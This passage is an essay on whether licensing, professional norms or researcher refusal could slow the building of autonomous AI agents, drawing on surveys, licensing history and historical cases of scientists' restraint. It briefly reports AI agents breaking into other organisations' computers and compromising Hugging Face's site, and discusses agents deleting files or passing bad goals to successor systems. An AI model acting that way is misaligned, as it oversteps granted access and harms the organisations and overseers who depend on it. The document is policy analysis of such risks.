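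Schneider and colleagues' second experiment comes close to testing the claim about carelessness. This time the harmful job involved spreading a falsehood about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Computer players filled any job that people refused, so refusing couldn't reduce the number of harmful jobs. Anyone hired could pay a small sum to shrink the transfer. People who had behaved honestly in an earlier test still applied less often than the others, 79% of the time against 97%. Across the harmful job and a beneficial version of it, the honest people paid to improve the outcome in 40% of cases and the others in 16%. So when honest people stayed away, they did leave work to people who took less care.

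Surprisingly, though, the people hired for the harmful job paid to improve the outcome about twice as often as those hired for the beneficial one. Schneider and colleagues suggest that higher pay explains part of this, and that some workers may have wanted to make up for taking the job.

Companies use the same argument about their rivals. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 wrote that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose five companies are building agents, each with a different level of care. The four most careful can truthfully say that a less careful company will carry on if they stop. The fifth probably believes the same, since few companies think of themselves as the reckless one, so all five carry on.

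The argument fails because a company is not in Sophie's position. When Sophie takes a vacancy, she keeps somebody else out of it, but a company that builds an agent doesn't stop its rivals from building theirs and may well make them hurry. The comparison with Schindler fails for a similar reason. He could do good by running his factories badly, but a company that wants to build agents first has to run well. The argument would still hold if the leader could take most of the market, or if it used its lead to make agents safer. A company that sincerely believes the argument should also welcome a limit that binds its rivals, since their behaviour is its only justification for continuing.

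A clear norm may make it harder for people to excuse a selfish act by saying that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper on a series of experiments, reported that people did not use this excuse where a social norm already condemned the act. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious and calls the data consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Sceptics can accept even the stronger version, because engineers have no clear norm against selling an agent that works without approval, and it is hard to see how one would form while every company can say that its competitors would sell one anyway.

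## The case for licensing AI engineers

Advocates of licensing would create the missing norm by law. No company could release an agent without a licensed engineer's approval, and an engineer who approved a dangerous one could lose her licence. Companies could no longer use their competitors as an excuse, because the competitors' engineers would face the same penalty.

When the ACM (2002) set out its opposition to licensing software engineers, it distinguished licences from certificates. A certificate is a recognised body's statement that somebody is competent, and people can work without one. A licence is a legal requirement for doing certain work.

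### What the proposals would require

Strümke and colleagues, who described the developer's dilemma, propose licensing everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems, using categories from the European Union's proposed AI law. An organisation in each country would keep a register of developers and maintain the profession's code of ethics. Legislators would make the licence compulsory but leave the content of the code to the profession. Developers who behaved unethically could lose their licences. Strümke and colleagues expect licensing to protect developers, because an employer has little reason to replace someone who objects if every replacement would follow the same code.

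*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) contains the most detailed scheme. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, was writing mainly about biased, faulty and manipulative systems. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) reports that after agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026, she said she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon.

Under Sharma's scheme, the federal government would set up a licensing board, which would first decide what work to reserve for licensed engineers. Training models would count, but the board would have to settle whether collecting the training data or testing the model also did. It could revise these decisions later, just as nurse practitioners now do work that only doctors used to do. Sharma would leave research laboratories and open-source projects outside the scheme because they aren't selling a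 service to the public. This exclusion matters for pacing because a company that kept its most capable agent for its own research might not need a licensed engineer.

Applicants would take a degree that covered safety, security and ethics, and then prove their competence. Very few AI programmes required those subjects when Sharma wrote. Architecture gives an idea of how demanding this could be. American architects need a degree, a pass in a six-part exam and often several years of documented experience. They usually get their licence more than ten years after starting university, according to Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*.

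Next, the profession would write its standards. Sharma wants these to be much more specific than existing codes of ethics, and her model is the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis. To produce it, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing the literature, testing draft criteria and taking criticism from the public. An equivalent for agents might replace "keep a human in control" with a list of actions, such as deleting data or moving money, that always need a person's approval.

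Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. The board would investigate and hold a hearing. It could order more training, fine the engineer, or suspend or revoke her licence. People harmed by an AI system could also sue her for malpractice, even if they had never been her customers.

Large teams make it hard to say who is to blame for a failure, so Sharma would borrow a rule from civil engineering and hold whoever gives an AI product its final approval responsible for the whole product. After a walkway collapse killed 114 people at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, the engineer in charge argued that each engineer had been responsible for his own part of the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee ruled that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

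Some people would settle for an oath instead of a license. The TIME essay *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath", which young engineers would take much as new doctors recite theirs. An engineer who broke the oath might feel guilty, but she could keep working.

### One engineer, with and without a licence

Suppose Nadia works on an agent that manages customers' servers. The agent asks for approval before it deletes anything, which annoys customers. On Monday her manager tells her to remove the approval step and release the new version by Friday.

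Without licensing, Nadia can object, but her manager can give the job to her colleague Tom. If she keeps objecting, the company can dismiss her. The new version goes out on Friday or perhaps a few days late.

Now suppose Nadia and Tom are both licensed, the profession's code requires approval for irreversible actions, and the law requires a licensed engineer to sign off every release. Nadia refuses and cites the rule. Her manager can still ask Tom to write the code, but Tom would risk his own licence by signing off the release. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, so the company would also have a financial reason to drop the idea. Nadia also keeps her job. In her 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma emphasised that engineers could dissent from an order without having to resign.

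The threat of losing his licence deters Tom more if he thinks the board is likely to take it away. Suppose he earns $500,000 a year, could earn $200,000 in work that needs no licence, and has 20 years left before he retires. Losing his licence would cost him $6 million. If he thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of that, the expected cost is $300,000, and a smaller bonus won't tempt him. If he thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, a bonus of just over $6,000 is enough. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards are short of staff and money and tolerate poor care as a result. She would give the AI board a proper budget and might hand enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

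The code's wording also matters. Courts defer to expert opinion when they judge professionals, and following a minority view is not malpractice if a responsible school of thought supports it. Sharma likes this rule because it protects careful engineers and allows experiments. But if the code required only "appropriate human oversight", and some respected engineers thought an activity log was enough, the rule would protect Tom when he signed.

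Sharma also hopes that licensed engineers would slow the AI race by refusing orders to build faster when obeying would risk malpractice. Such refusals could delay the release of a badly tested agent. A licensing board would probably struggle to decide that a company was training its next model too soon, because there is no standard for how quickly companies may do so.

### Texas and the software engineering exam

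In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. The state's engineering board told an ACM panel that it wanted to assure public safety, but the panel concluded that no licence could do that yet. *Viewpoint*, a column in the ACM's magazine, explained the ACM Council's position that programmers had no equivalent of structural engineers' building codes.

In May 1999 the ACM Council declared licensing "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. A year later it pulled out of a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee was focusing too much on licences. The ACM also objected because software engineers could be licensed only as Professional Engineers, whose exams covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. It worried too that the public would treat a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which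 nobody could give.

In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two professors at the Houston university, who had been sceptical of licensing from the outset, reviewed its results after four years. They found that it had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. Licensing did lead the university to rename its software engineering course "software construction".

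Texas at first let experienced engineers qualify without an exam. It ended that route in 2006, and for the next few years applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. A dedicated national exam followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering exams, reported in 2018 that it had held the exam five times for a total of 81 candidates. Only 19 people registered for the April 2018 exam, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

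Other small branches of engineering drew more candidates. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 37 in agricultural and biological engineering and 317 in chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). IEEE-USA pointed out one obstacle, which was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many competent programmers had the wrong background. Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, said it was hard to get people to take an exam when the state boards weren't regulating the work.

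### The industrial exemption

Software companies' employees didn't need the licence. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts a company's full-time employees when they design or develop the company's own products, and it explicitly counts computer software as a product. Consultants who offer engineering services to the public are not exempt. The Rice professors noted that companies, rather than independent engineers, write most of the software that can endanger the public, so the licence didn't cover most of the people it was meant for.

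This exemption is much older than software licensing. By 1940 most states had licensing laws for engineers, and industrial companies began lobbying for exemptions for their staff instead of fighting the laws, according to *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023). Their lobbying succeeded. In January 2023, 38 states exempted engineers in manufacturing, and 38 exempted those in defence, space or aerospace. The average state had about 14 exemptions, and Texas had 23. In 1978 only about 30% of practising American engineers held a licence.

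Companies defend the exemption by arguing that they are already liable for their products. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers has added that many companies operate in several states with different licensing laws. Two critics, Swenty and Swenty, call the exemptions a significant factor in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the BP oil spill in 2010 and a gas explosion in Massachusetts in 2018 that killed one person and injured 21. After the explosion, Massachusetts ended its exemption for gas company engineers.

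A licensing law for AI engineers that copied the industrial exemption would exempt nearly everyone at the frontier labs, because they develop their employers' own software. The proposals by Sharma and by Strümke and colleagues would therefore need a law without the exemption, and companies would probably lobby to include it, as they did in 1940.

Texas might be able to act without a new law. The Legislature left the state's engineering board the power to require a licensed engineer's seal on certain manufactured products that the public uses, if public safety requires it. Since software counts as a manufactured product, the board could arguably require a seal on some agents. Licensed software engineers would have to provide the seals, and there can't be many of them after the failure of the exam.

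### Doctors at executions and psychologists at interrogations

Executions test what medicine's licences and boards can achieve when the government wants the work done.

The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980, and its opposition has sometimes had an effect. In February 2006 a federal judge ruled that California could execute Michael Morales only if it changed its drugs or had an anaesthetist there to make sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to do it, but they withdrew hours beforehand when they learned that they might have to intervene if something went wrong. The state called off the execution and has not executed anyone since, although later lawsuits and a moratorium that the governor declared in 2019 explain most of the delay.

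North Carolina's medical board announced in 2007 that it could discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state's prison department sued, and in 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board had no power to punish them, because state law required a doctor to be present. Other states kept doctors' identities secret or protected the doctors from discipline by their boards, and prisons also used nurses and paramedics. American states have executed more than 1,500 people since 1980.

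Psychologists had weaker rules on interrogation than doctors did. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA hired two psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, who designed its brutal interrogation programme. Their company received $81 million. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association decided that psychologists could ethically assist with national-security interrogations. A year later the associations representing American doctors and psychiatrists told their members not to take a direct part in interrogations. The Pentagon responded by preferring psychologists, so the doctors' refusal moved the work to another profession.

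The state boards didn't fill the gap. Texas's psychology board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell in 2011. In 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer the American Psychological Association had hired to investigate, found that the association's officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep its ethical guidance loose. The association's council then voted 157 to 1 to ban members from national-security interrogations, and the military cut back psychologists' role at Guantánamo Bay, but the CIA's programme had already ended in 2009.

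These cases suggest that licences would do little to restrain military uses of AI. A government that wants the work done can change the rules, shield the people who do it or hire from another profession. Federal employees don't generally need a state engineering licence. Licences might work better for office agents, because governments have less reason to protect an engineer who releases one carelessly.

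### Who would need a licence

The term "AI engineer" has no settled definition. Strümke and colleagues quote other scholars who call the problem "a perfect definitional storm", because many people who build AI already belong to other professions and some belong to none.

Résumés show that "AI engineer" is a loose category. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026) examined 8.2 million American résumés dating from August 2022 to January 2026. It defines an occupation as a group of people who share a vocabulary and have otherwise similar working lives. A distinct AI vocabulary formed quickly in early 2024, but people in existing careers adopted it and no separate group formed around it. Nordfors discusses whether an official "AI Engineer" category might help create such a group.

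A licensing scheme could avoid much of the difficulty of defining an AI engineer by reserving a task for licence holders instead. Engineering already works this way, and 46 states let unlicensed people work directly for a licensed engineer. If the law reserved only the final approval of an agent, a company with 2,000 developers might need 50 licence holders. The company couldn't escape the rule by claiming that its employees weren't AI engineers, because releasing an agent without a licence holder's signature would be illegal. But it would also be easier for the company to choose 50 people who were likely to sign.

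### Who would write the rules

Critics of licensing argue that established professionals use it to keep newcomers out and keep prices high. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences are hard to justify, but she thinks the case for them is much better when customers can't judge the quality of a service, as with medicine and AI.

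She is more worried that a profession might lower its own standards or fail to enforce them. She would put members of the public on the board, along with as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, and have the government use antitrust law against boards that shut out competition. These measures deal with engineers who protect one another, but AI companies may be the bigger danger. Strümke and colleagues warn that large companies could "support" the organisations that write the codes and influence what goes into them. This can happen without any change in the law, as it did in the American Psychological Association's dealings with the Pentagon.

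If a licence took years to earn, a company couldn't quickly hire outsiders to replace engineers who refuse to build autonomous agents, so each refusal would slow development more. This would help people who want restraint.

### Work abroad and work done by AI

Companies could move development to a country that doesn't require licences. A law could partly prevent this by covering all agents sold in the country that passes it, so a foreign company would need a local licence holder to approve its product. The law would have no effect on a Chinese company selling agents in Brazil, or on unlicensed hobbyists running models at home. Sharma herself told Gosier that she doesn't expect the United States to slow down unless its competitors agree to do the same, and that Chinese laboratories are producing comparably powerful models. Foreign competition is a serious objection to licensing as a way to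 control the pace of AI. It matters less for safeguards on agents sold domestically, because Chinese companies would have to meet the same rule to sell there.

AI now writes much of the code, so it is less clear what a licensed engineer would be vouching for. Bellack thinks this strengthens the case for licences. Architects take responsibility for the plans they draw up for builders, and he expects software engineers to work in much the same way, writing specifications for coding agents and checking the results. A junior engineer with a team of agents can also do far more damage than one fixing small bugs by hand.

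But an architect can inspect a building, while an engineer may not have time to inspect the code. Suppose a company's agents write 20,000 lines a day and a careful engineer can check 200 lines an hour. Checking one day's output would take her 100 hours, so she would have to rely on automated tests and other AI systems. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing rules can't express what a licence means when the holder didn't produce the work. It suggests, among other things, making licence holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so they would have to pay for the harm it caused even if they had been careful. Few engineers would sign for an unsupervised agent on those terms unless their employer or an insurer covered the risk, and an insurer would want to know what the agent could do without human approval.

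## What AI researchers agree on about autonomous agents

A licensing board can enforce only the standards that a profession has agreed on, and a norm with no board behind it depends even more on that agreement. Most AI researchers object to building autonomous weapons, but a shared objection to building agents is much harder to find.

### Disapproval of military work

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, collected some of the best evidence that AI researchers share a norm. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, picked at random, and rated how strongly they supported or opposed researchers in the country where they worked working on each,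 from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

Respondents' average rating of work on lethal autonomous weapons was −1.3, and 58% strongly opposed it. Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies averaged −0.3, with 20% strongly opposed, and military logistics averaged 0.5, with 6% strongly opposed. The question was about other researchers' work, so these figures measure disapproval of colleagues, which is how people enforce a norm.

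Zhang and colleagues then asked the objectors what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. That 42% made up 31% of everyone who answered, so about three quarters of respondents must have opposed the weapons at least somewhat.

The survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in one answer, so it is unclear how many respondents would actually have left. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their papers were less influential. A frontier lab worries most about losing its own best researchers, so the 31% may overstate the pressure on its managers.

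People can also worry about a technology without disapproving of those who build it. Respondents to the same survey rated preventing mass surveillance among the five most important AI problems for companies and governments to manage, but on average they were close to neutral about colleagues building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies.

### Opinions about pace

Forecasts of catastrophe are poor evidence of a norm for the same reason. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran its third survey of the field, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 2,778 respondents, up from 738 in 2022, had all published at leading AI venues and made up about 15% of those invited. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's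 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticised how the survey framed its questions. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% may still think the benefits are worth the risk, or that her own company makes disaster less likely. We can't tell from her forecast whether she would think less of a colleague who builds agents.

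Until recently, surveys that asked about benefits or pauses found little support for restraint. In a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were equal and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The AAAI, an international association of AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 study. Seventy percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to the technology news site The Decoder, although 82% wanted public control of any human-level AI that private companies developed. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a November survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

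Opinion may well have moved, since agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer and hundreds of laboratory employees had signed a statement on pacing. But the questions also differed. A pause until AI is safe could last decades, while slowing down could mean a delay of a few months, so a researcher could oppose a pause and favour slowing down.

### Fear of automated research without an agreed limit

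Interviews with researchers about automating their own work come closer to the subject of agents. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere, out of 182 invited, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found some participants through an AI safety training programme, so the group may have been more worried than the field as a whole, although they also looked for people who disagreed with them.

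Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would speed up every other danger, or that progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control it. But the participants disagreed about whether to set "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when crossed.

A forecaster in the group said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, an inspector could check a rule that no AI may start training a new model without a person's approval. But a company could obey that rule while AI systems chose the experiments, wrote the code and analysed the results, and an employee clicked "approve" once a day. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" would cover that company, but nobody could say exactly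 when the company had broken it. A frontier-lab researcher added that it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were complying. Another worried that a limit set too early would block useful work, and one set too late would be useless.

Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. These reports would at least let other researchers see what they might object to. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI systems that can do AI research internal, where outsiders can't see them.

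The interviews also suggest that the people best placed to shame a company are the least alarmed. Frontier-lab researchers told Field and colleagues that they often discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics, who make up much of the community that reviews papers and confers reputations, were more sceptical. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The people who worry most about automated research often work for the companies pursuing it. A professor from China said that people there mostly thought an explosion in AI ability was impossible or years away, so a norm based on that fear might not take hold there.

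### The case for a norm against full autonomy

Some researchers do want a rule about agents themselves. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), grade systems by how much control the AI model has over what the program does. They worked at Hugging Face, whose site OpenAI's agents compromised the following year.

At the lowest level, the model produces text and has no influence on what the program does next. One level up, the model chooses between paths that the programmer laid down, such as sending a customer's message to either billing or technical support. Above that, it decides how to use tools such as a search engine. A multi-step agent also decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, which Mitchell and colleagues call fully autonomous, the model writes new code and runs it.

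They argue that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over, and that people can get much of the benefit without handing over full control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported thousands of incoming Soviet missiles. Because the computers could not respond on their own, people were able to check other warning systems and discover the mistake.

Programmers buy agents to write and run code. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, Claude Code looks fully autonomous when it does this with approvals switched off, which is how its experienced users often work. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the term for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that fixes a login page because a customer asked would break a norm against full autonomy under the first definition but comply with it under the second.

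In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that surpass human intelligence, and they propose that researchers build a "Scientist AI" instead. It would explain the world from observations and answer questions, stating how uncertain it was, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it to speed up science, to help design smarter AI safely, and to estimate whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm, so they could block dangerous actions.

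Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to stop such a system from becoming an agent. One is to fix its training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, because otherwise the system might learn to change the world to score better. Another is to ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read its answer. It then has less to gain by picking an answer that would influence events.

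A norm against developing autonomous agents is easier to keep when researchers have other work to do, and the Scientist AI would provide some. But an ordinary programmer could undo much of the protection with a short program that repeatedly asks the system which step would best achieve her goal, carries out the answer and reports the result. The combination would be an agent, so the norm would have to cover what people build around a model as well as the model itself.

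### The case for building agents

Many researchers think agents are useful and people can manage the risks. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that AI might automate research without it being "that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm by preventing progress. Another expected the change to be gradual, which would give people time to notice problems.

Some evidence supports them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. Before the experiments, they asked twelve of their co-authors what was most likely to go wrong. Seven chose creativity and judgement, and only one chose execution. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers. If agents lack judgement about which research is worth doing, people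 will stay involved in AI research for longer. But an agent can delete a customer's files or break into a website without good research ideas, so the result is little reassurance about agents already on sale.

Other researchers argue that AI safety requires capable agents. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, co-led by Jan Leike, to build an automated AI safety researcher. The reasoning is that if AI systems speed up the development of more capable models, human safety researchers won't be able to keep pace unless they have AI systems that can design and run experiments and act on the results without waiting for a person each time.

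Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to use agents to build smarter AI. An agent with bad goals could pass them on to the next system, and the people relying on it might be unable to tell. With a Scientist AI, people could run the experiments themselves, which would be safer but slower. The slower pace matters less if companies can agree to slow down together. If they can't, refusing to build agents for safety research may leave that research further behind, so researchers' views on agents partly depend on whether they think a joint slowdown is possible.

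A commentary on the July statement, published in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, took the risks of automated research seriously but warned that slowing down could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour.

### What researchers do

Frontier labs are building agents that can do AI research, whatever they think of the risks. Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that improving AI's ability to program and do AI research is increasingly a top priority at these companies. One lab researcher he interviewed looked forward to a tool like Claude Code that would make him five times faster at coding. A professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

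Company leaders and staff voice concern while the work continues. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) notes that companies have started to pursue AI that designs better AI, while many of the people involved ask whether humanity should begin at all. He analyses the decision as a game in which each party chooses whether to start while another makes the same choice. Anthropic has called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

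People who want researchers to refuse are still proposing ways to begin. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months, which would take effect only if enough researchers across the frontier labs signed it. The pledge would interrupt signers' work temporarily, but a norm against using agents would affect nearly everything they do. Lab staff use coding agents every day. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026), which measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, asked how much people would have to be paid to give up their AI tools.

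| Kind of work | Evidence of objection | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | In 2019, 58% strongly opposed colleagues' work on them and 31% said they would resign or threaten to (Zhang and colleagues) | Firm, at least in principle |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | In the same survey, 20% strongly opposed it and the average was close to neutral | Divided |
| Very rapid automated AI research | 20 of 25 interviewees ranked it among the worst risks, but they split over red lines (Field and colleagues) | Widespread fear, no agreed limit |
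| Ordinary agents | Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy, while lab staff use agents daily | Little sign of a norm |

Most people who objected to autonomous weapons in 2019 probably did not work on them, so they could follow a norm against them without giving anything up. That norm was also easy to define. A norm against agents that work without approval would require researchers to give up tools they rely on, and they would first have to agree on which agents it covered.

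A narrower rule against building "self-sovereign" agents might attract more support. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of such agents, which earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Engineers could agree to this rule without giving up their coding tools. Companies would also find it easy to accept, because they make their money from agents that work for customers.

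## When physicists and biologists held back

AI researchers have no shared norm against ordinary agents, so the evidence on whether one could hold comes from other fields. Some AI researchers have already looked to biology. In 2017 they met to agree on principles for AI at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had settled rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Scientists' record of holding back from dangerous work is mixed, and it begins with a failure.

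### Keeping fission secret

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, dismissed the idea.

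In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard's friends then won over leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the journal's editor. Under their plan, researchers would still send papers to journals to protect their credit, but the journals would delay printing them, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

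The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris, which had made the same discovery. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting it. If they held back and others published, they might lose the credit and then the money to develop nuclear power. They had seen a mistaken American news report that the Washington group had beaten them to the discovery. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's account of the bomb project, Smyth blames Joliot's refusal on a letter that one group sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

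In early April Joliot cabled that he would publish. His team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases appeared two weeks later and prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The Columbia group gave up on the agreement, which had lasted about three weeks, and published too.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he held back his own paper on how to make a reactor work and persuaded others to withhold theirs. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs almost none, so a reactor could use it to slow them down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he agreed when a senior Columbia physicist asked. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, rejected carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart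 thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In June 1940, with France collapsing, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, who decided which ones the journals could print. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on the subject. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists, because those without an established reputation gave up more by not publishing. The committee's review lasted until the government's wartime secrecy replaced it.

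People who worry about AI have taken some encouragement from physicists' secrecy about nuclear research. According to *New report* (2015) from MIRI, an organisation that works on AI risk, the physicist Leo Szilard kept many sensitive results out of print and seems to have encouraged others to do the same. But the physicists limited only what they published while continuing the research, and their secrecy helped their own side build the atomic bomb first. Secrecy about agents may likewise help a frontier lab get ahead of its rivals without slowing its work.

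### Leaving the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, quit the atomic bomb project. He had arrived at Los Alamos, its main laboratory, in January 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he said that fear of a German bomb was his only reason for taking part. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. The museum calls him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

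Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb the following July. Leaving caused him considerable trouble. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the laboratory's intelligence chief had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A box holding all his research notes disappeared on the train to New York. He spent the rest of his career in medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

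Rotblat believed most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Others wanted to see whether their calculations were right, or thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. This last group might have followed someone else's example, as in Granovetter's model, but Rotblat had to tell people he was worried about his wife in Poland.

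### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but Mertz dropped the project.

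By 1973 other researchers had moved animal genes into bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. One kind gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that the moratorium was "universally observed". They helped organise the meeting, so they are not neutral witnesses, but historians at the US National Library of Medicine agree with their account.

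Seven months later about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and decided, over some prominent objections, to let the research proceed under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of these projects, issued the rules in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes them in detail. For the most dangerous experiments, scientists needed airlocks and protective clothing and had to shower on the way out. Some of these experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withdraw a project's money if its researchers broke the rules.

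The dangers turned out to be minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated.

The biologists also had a selfish reason to be careful. Berg later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as quoted in *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing. Federal, state and local legislators proposed controls in the 1970s, but none became law.

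Commercial interest began before the pause was over. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, both of whom had signed Berg's letter. Most researchers in the field learned of the application only after Asilomar. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the mistake, they kept working with the resulting material for about a month, and eventually destroyed it. An observer of Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

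### Refusing Star Wars money

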